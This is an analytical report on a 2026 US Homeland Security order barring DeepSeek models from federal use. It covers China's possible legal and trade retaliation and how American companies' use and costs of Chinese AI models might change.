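The unreliable entity list is one of these tools. Under rules issued in September 2020, the Commerce Ministry can list a foreign company that endangers China's interests, or that cuts off normal dealings with a Chinese company and seriously harms it. The ministry can then bar the foreign company from trading with or investing in China. The ministry first used the list in February 2023, when it added Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon unit over arms sales to Taiwan.

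The case of PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, is closer to DeepSeek's. In September 2024 the ministry began investigating whether PVH was boycotting cotton from Xinjiang, a region from which the United States bans most imports over forced labor. The ministry put PVH on the list on 4 February 2025. The case shows that Beijing will punish a company for shunning Chinese suppliers, even when American law pushes it to. But a firm that only runs DeepSeek's free weights has no dealings with DeepSeek to cut off, so Beijing would have a much weaker argument for punishing it.

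The text of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 goes further. It lets the government freeze assets, refuse visas and ban transactions when a foreign state takes "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organizations and interferes in China's internal affairs. China first used the law in July 2021, against former US Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and six other people and organizations, a week after the United States imposed sanctions over Hong Kong.

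Article 12 of the law forbids anyone to carry out or help with such foreign measures, and lets the injured Chinese party sue for damages in a Chinese court. DeepSeek could in theory sue an American company that removed its models from products for federal agencies. The Commerce Ministry's published text of the October statement calls the DeepSeek order a "discriminatory restrictive measure", which is the law's term. But Chinese officials use that term often, so it is weak evidence that anyone was preparing a case. A judgment would matter mainly to companies with assets or customers in China.

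#### Antitrust inquiries

China's market regulator can investigate a foreign company under the Anti-Monopoly Law, which took effect in 2008. On 9 December 2024, a week after new US chip restrictions, the regulator opened an inquiry into Nvidia over conditions attached to its purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law.

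China can use an inquiry into an American company as a bargaining tool because its regulator can escalate or drop the case without changing any rule. The regulator opened a case against Google on 4 February 2025, the day new American tariffs took effect, and reportedly dropped it that September while the two governments were negotiating. Nvidia and Google would be awkward targets for retaliation over the DeepSeek ban, since Nvidia offers DeepSeek's models to American programmers and Google's cloud business has also offered them.

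#### Export controls

Export controls are China's most powerful means of retaliation because American manufacturers depend on some Chinese materials. The Export Control Law of December 2020 lets the government license or ban exports of "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. In June 2026 the Commerce Ministry used these powers against ten American companies, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones and the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. According to NPR, people in other countries may not pass Chinese dual-use goods on to these companies, but Chinese exporters can apply for permission if a sale is "genuinely necessary".

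China could also retaliate by letting old restrictions return. After the Busan meeting, it suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026 and most of its October 2025 rare earth controls until 10 November 2026. Whether Beijing has formally extended the two suspensions is unconfirmed, although it has agreed to keep the wider trade truce. Reviving either set of controls over DeepSeek would be far out of proportion, because it would harm American factories in response to a ban on software in federal agencies.

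#### The October proposal on technology exports

China also controls exports of know-how, through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export at all or may export only with a license. The legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and regulations on technology imports and exports. In August 2020 the government added algorithms that recommend content to individual users. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, because the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, had developed its recommendation algorithm.

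On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Science and Technology Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and others in biomedicine and solar power. ABC News reported that the plans would restrict exports of certain advanced AI models.

The proposal was probably not a response to the ban on DeepSeek. It came three days before Homeland Security made its order public. Beijing might have heard of the order earlier, because American law required the government to notify DeepSeek, but the proposal also covers biomedicine and solar power, which have little to do with a ban on one AI company.

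The proposal could still affect the same American users. If the final rules covered model weights, DeepSeek might need a license before publishing a new model's weights. American companies could keep the copies they already had but might not get the next version. Such a rule could do more to drive DeepSeek out of American products than Homeland Security's order, which does not restrict private use. It would also damage DeepSeek, whose reputation abroad depends on its open models. The ministry may exempt published weights, since it has said it supports open-source sharing. It is unconfirmed whether the government has adopted the proposal.

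### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, two days after the ministry's threat over chips. Xi said the two sides must "manage differences", and Trump praised their "very special relationship" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

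The main result for trade was that the existing truce survived. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to maintain it beyond its expiry in January 2027 and discussed roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions. The tariff deal was still unfinished the next day, when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts questioned how long the goodwill would last and pointed to the new chip restrictions and shifting politics in Washington. A three-way meeting with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, produced nothing new on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

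The leaders agreed that AI needs "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of the known results concerned the DeepSeek order, and it is unconfirmed whether either leader raised it.

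The meeting gave Beijing more reason to wait. DeepSeek had little business with the US government to lose, and retaliating over the ban before January would risk the truce and the tariff cuts.

### Reasons to act and to hold back

The best argument for expecting retaliation is China's response to the Pentagon's list in June. Like the DeepSeek order, that list restricts government contracts but not private business, yet Beijing retaliated within days of its warning, only a month after Trump and Xi had met. If China did not respond to the DeepSeek order, Washington might conclude that it could ban other Chinese models from government use without retaliation. Other governments might also copy the clause on third-party products.

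The Pentagon's list was a bigger provocation than Homeland Security's order, which names one company and its affiliates. The list named several of China's largest technology companies and linked them to the military, which can put off investors and private customers. Civilian agencies seem to have used DeepSeek very little, so Beijing would struggle to show the "substantive" harm it set as its condition for acting.

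Retaliation could also turn useful allies against Beijing. According to Xinhua, the Commerce Ministry noted in July that nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The American companies that do the most to spread DeepSeek's models also have the most to lose from Chinese penalties. Beijing is also trying to reassure foreign investors. In its statement of 1 December, the ministry cited a US-China Business Council survey in which 92% of companies reported making a profit in China, and said that law-abiding businesses had nothing to fear.

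Escalation would be a considerable risk for Beijing because it could lead Washington to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, its export blacklist. A listing would restrict DeepSeek's access to American technology, which would hurt the company far more than losing a few government users. Washington reportedly held off on a listing to avoid raising tensions. It has another reason to hesitate, as TechRadar expected a listing to anger American companies that use DeepSeek as a cheaper alternative to American models.

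Beijing will probably leave the order unanswered or add it to a longer list of complaints when it next retaliates for something else. A listing would make retaliation more likely, because Beijing could then easily argue that Washington had caused substantive harm.

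## American companies' use of Chinese models after the order

Homeland Security's order does not bind private companies outside their federal work, and DeepSeek's open models remain widely available in the United States, as ABC News noted. The order could still change what companies do if their customers, insurers or investors take it as a warning. Five days after the order became public, *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) reported that experts thought it might influence how software firms and cloud providers choose models. Worldwide use of DeepSeek has grown since then. It is unconfirmed whether any American company or cloud provider has dropped DeepSeek because of the order.

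### Use before October 2026

The most widely quoted figures come from the gateway OpenRouter, which counts the tokens each model handles. Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens there in the first half of 2025, according to CNBC figures that Park reported for the news site Forkast. From 8 February 2026 their share was at least 30% every week and peaked at 46%. In July it was about 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that DeepSeek had become American companies' most popular choice in recent months.

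*More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reports spending data from Ramp, which manages corporate spending for more than 50,000 businesses. Ramp found that only 0.1% of American businesses paid DeepSeek in April 2026, compared with 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of trending software vendors in June, but that list tracks first-time purchases, so a company with very few customers can top it. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said the new buyers were paying DeepSeek directly and so were probably sending their data to servers in China. The published security arguments against using DeepSeek are strongest for this kind of use.

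Other companies pay a platform to run open models for them. Fortune (2026) reported that the share of AI-buying businesses on Ramp doing this rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. These platforms also offer American models, so the share using Chinese ones may be smaller. Ramp concluded in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that growth in business adoption of Chinese models "may be overrated" and had not visibly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

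The two sets of figures can both be right. OpenRouter measures volume, and one startup running agents day and night can use more tokens than hundreds of offices where staff occasionally ask a chatbot a question. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) warned that OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. Most American businesses buy from OpenAI or Anthropic directly, so OpenRouter probably overstates the Chinese share of all business use. Ramp's figures probably understate it, because a company pays DeepSeek nothing if it downloads the model weights, and pays Amazon rather than DeepSeek if it uses them through Amazon.

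Free offers also inflate token counts. On 1 August the coding tool OpenCode handled 8 trillion tokens with DeepSeek's V4 Flash, but 5 trillion came from free trials, according to Wallstreetcn's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*. Weekly traffic for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash on OpenRouter fell by about 55% when a free period ended in the autumn, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*.

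Download counts and surveys add little evidence of how widely American companies use Chinese models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads worldwide in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. But downloads don't measure use, since a single copy may serve a million people or none. eWeek cited research by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as showing that 80% of developers who use open-source tools build with Chinese models. The figure appears to come from a 2025 remark by Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, who was estimating the share among the minority of startups that use open models.

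### Why companies chose them

Lindy, a San Francisco startup, sells AI assistants that manage email and arrange meetings. It relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude until its bill exceeded the combined salaries of more than two dozen employees. According to *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* (李, 2026), it then moved to DeepSeek's V4, which cut the cost of running its models by 90% and saved millions of dollars. Lindy's founder, Flo Crivello, called the switch "a very, very simple business decision".

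eWeek reported that Airbnb has relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has used Qwen, Kimi and Z.AI's GLM to cut costs, according to TechCentral.ie.

Chinese models have attractions besides price. Fortune noted that a company that runs open weights itself can be surer that nobody is using its data to train a competing product. It can also fine-tune the model for its own work. The American coding company Cursor made its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor acknowledged the Chinese base in March 2026, after users had spotted it, so many Composer users had been working with a Chinese-derived model without knowing it.

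### How a federal ban could spread

The Kaspersky case shows that a ban on government use can affect private sales. Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky's antivirus software days before Homeland Security's directive of September 2017, and Office Depot followed just afterwards. Kaspersky's sales in North America fell by 8% that year and by about a quarter in 2018. But shoppers could easily switch to another antivirus program at a similar price, whereas a startup that switched from DeepSeek to Claude might pay ten times as much.

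Companies that sell to both the government and private customers are the most likely to change their use of Chinese models. If the maker of the Treasury's contract summarizer also sells it to banks, the company must remove DeepSeek from the Treasury's version. If it keeps DeepSeek in the banks' version, it must test every update twice. A small vendor may prefer to have one version without DeepSeek. Large software companies often have separate government versions already, so they can more easily keep DeepSeek in their commercial ones.

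The order may affect companies with no federal customers through security questionnaires. Before banks buy software, they usually ask the vendor where their data will go and which other companies will handle it. After October, they might add a question about DeepSeek. If they ask only whether the product "uses DeepSeek", a vendor running the weights in Virginia would have to give the same answer as one sending data to Hangzhou. Vendors often prepare one set of answers for all their customers, so a few cautious banks could influence what other customers get.

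Insurers could ask similar questions before covering a company against data breaches. Investors might worry that a startup built on DeepSeek could never sell to the government, or that a federal contractor would not want to acquire it. It is unconfirmed whether any insurer or investor has changed its terms since October.

Cloud providers could have a much larger effect, because many companies use only the models their provider offers. If Amazon or Microsoft removed DeepSeek from its commercial catalogue, thousands of customers would have to find another host or another model. The order gives neither company much reason to do so, since both have separate cloud regions for government work and can leave DeepSeek out of those.

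Fear of a wider ban can affect any company, regardless of its customers. The threats began before the order became public. In early July, Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, reported that the government was unhappy about companies turning to Chinese models to save money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction foreign models that had stolen from American companies. Officials revived the idea of a ban after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

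A ban on downloadable models would be hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a company can run the weights in a private data center with no internet connection, where regulators would struggle to tell which model it was using. But a company choosing a model for the next three years may avoid DeepSeek even if it thinks a ban is unlikely, because replacing the model later could be expensive. eWeek described startups that had spent months writing code and prompts around particular Chinese models.

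The July threats seem to have had little effect at the time, since Chinese models accounted for about 60% of American companies' OpenRouter traffic that month. The order is firmer evidence of what Washington is willing to do, but it is much narrower than the measures officials threatened.

### Traffic since October

Use of DeepSeek on OpenRouter more than doubled in the seven weeks around the order's publication. The table combines weekly figures from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026); Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026); DoNews; Yicai Global's November article; and an AI-written market report from 金融界, *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017周调用量100万亿Token，连续六周居首* (2026).

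| Week ending | All models (trillion tokens) | DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, both versions (trillion tokens) | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | 172 | 41 | 24% |
| 25 October | 188 | 51.6 | 27% |
| 1 November | 194 | 63 | 32% |
| 22 November | 210 | 80.4 | 38% |
| 29 November | 252 | 113.5 | 45% |

These figures rule out a collapse in worldwide use, but they reveal little about American companies. OpenRouter has customers around the world, so American companies could have cut back while developers elsewhere used more. V4.1-Flash-1017 had also just come out when the order became public. According to DoNews, programmers got the new version without changing their code, and its improved coding skills suited agents, which use many tokens. The release may have offset a drop in use caused by the order.

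In the week to 22 November, the American models among OpenRouter's top nine gained almost 30% while the Chinese ones lost 6.7%. These totals do not necessarily show that companies were switching, because the Chinese model V4.1-Flash-1017 grew by 16% in the same week, and the totals can jump when a model enters or leaves the top nine.

American models remain much stronger where companies spend the most money. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of OpenRouter spending on programming, the largest category, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*). Companies seem to use DeepSeek for large amounts of cheap work and pay more for a smaller amount of difficult work.

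### What companies could use instead

The easiest replacement for a DeepSeek model may be another Chinese model that the order does not cover, such as Qwen or Kimi. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks second in software spending, which suggests that customers find it good enough to pay for. But companies that leave DeepSeek for fear of a wider ban would face much the same risk with Qwen or Kimi, because the US government has also accused their developers, Alibaba and Moonshot, of distillation.

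Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is an American open-weight alternative. On Amazon's own coding test, it passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If software could check the results, Ergo would still cost about an eighth as much as Claude per correct task. If a person had to find and fix the extra failures, that work could easily cancel out the saving. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests, so a company that switched from Kimi to Ergo might get weaker code.

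The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October. According to The Next Web, the model has a trillion parameters. That is more than three times as many as the V4 Flash version that Nvidia offers, so Large 4 needs much more memory and is a poor replacement for companies that chose DeepSeek because it was cheap to run. Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the nine most used models on OpenRouter in November, after the platform had offered it for free in the summer. Current prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and Large 4 are unconfirmed, so a full comparison isn't yet possible.

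#### The cost of summarizing contracts

Suppose the summarizer handles 10,000 contracts a month, each 20,000 tokens long, and the model writes 2,000 tokens for each, including its reasoning. That comes to 200 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month.

DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash is 1 yuan per million tokens of new input and 4 yuan per million tokens of output, according to 宋 (2026), in *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑*. At those prices, 200 million tokens of new input and 20 million tokens of output a month would cost 280 yuan, or about $42. DeepSeek charges double at peak times, which would raise the bill to about $83. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens in July, when Park compared the two companies' prices, so the input alone would cost $1,000.

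The vendor would therefore pay at least $900 a month more for GPT-5.5, or about nine cents per contract, which is a small sum for a business. If an engineer who costs $5,000 a week needed two weeks to change the model and retest the summaries, the switch would cost as much as about 11 months of the extra charges. Keeping a separate DeepSeek version for private customers would save the vendor very little, so a small vendor is more likely to drop DeepSeek for everyone.

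A company with a hundred times the traffic would pay over $90,000 a month more for GPT-5.5 than for DeepSeek, so it would have a much better reason to keep DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 is expensive for such simple work, though, and a cheaper American model would narrow the gap.

Prices per token can also be misleading. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, V4.1 Flash produced about 89,000 output tokens per task, compared with 62,000 for the previous model, 宋 reported. Although DeepSeek had cut the output price by 11%, the output for an average task cost over a quarter more, about five cents, up from about four. DeepSeek promised that the October version would produce shorter outputs, which may have lowered the cost again.

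### Costs, competition and dependence

In July, 179 American technology founders and companies wrote to the White House through the Little Tech Association to defend access to open-weight models, including foreign ones. They warned that broad restrictions would raise development costs and leave small companies dependent on a few suppliers, 李 reported. They asked instead for safeguards against specific risks.

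Their argument is convincing against a general ban. Lindy's savings were large, and a startup with an affordable model bill can try products that would otherwise lose money. The argument is much weaker against Homeland Security's order, because Lindy can still use DeepSeek under it. The title of 李's article in *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state magazine, claims that American startups are already "picking up the bill", but 李 names no startup whose costs have risen because of the order.

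Cheap Chinese models might also benefit companies that don't use them, by forcing American developers to lower prices. Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told 陈 that American developers were working to reduce token costs. But Ramp had seen no broad price cuts and thought this was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had lost few business customers.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that companies will regret depending on cheap models. If China's October proposal on technology exports kept DeepSeek from publishing new weights, American companies would have to stay on an aging model or quickly rebuild their products. A federal ban somewhat improves American developers' chances of selling their own open models, which would make such a cutoff less disruptive.

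The order does little to reduce that dependence, because it covers a small market and names only one company. A vendor that replaces DeepSeek with Kimi still depends on a Chinese developer. Restrictions can also make dependence harder to see. eWeek warned that a crackdown could push developers toward channels that are harder to monitor. A company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model also has less reason to mention it if customers might object.

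Homeland Security's order probably has a small direct effect on costs, innovation or dependence. A restriction on all American companies would have much larger effects, and the case for it would depend on whether models like Ergo can do the same work at a similar price. By 5 December, Ergo had been available for only four days, which is too short to tell.

### Data that would show an effect

The most useful figures would be OpenRouter's weekly totals for American companies alone, broken down by model. If the order mainly discouraged companies from using DeepSeek, DeepSeek's American traffic should have fallen after 19 October relative to Qwen's and Kimi's. If it made companies nervous about Chinese models in general, all three should have lost share to American models. A comparison with DeepSeek's traffic from other countries would help separate the order's effect from that of the new model,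 which customers everywhere received at the same time.

Ramp could compare companies that sell to the government with companies that don't. If the order's effects are spreading through vendors that keep one version of their product for all customers, companies with federal contracts should stop paying DeepSeek first. If companies are more worried about a wider ban, the two groups should behave alike. Only about one business in a thousand pays DeepSeek directly, so Ramp would need a very large sample to see a difference.

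Cloud catalogues and vendors' public lists of the companies that handle their customers' data would show changes that payment records miss. Researchers could compare saved copies of these pages from before and after 19 October. They would still need to ask why a vendor had removed DeepSeek, since the vendor might have found a better model. A vendor that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers would not have to list the company.
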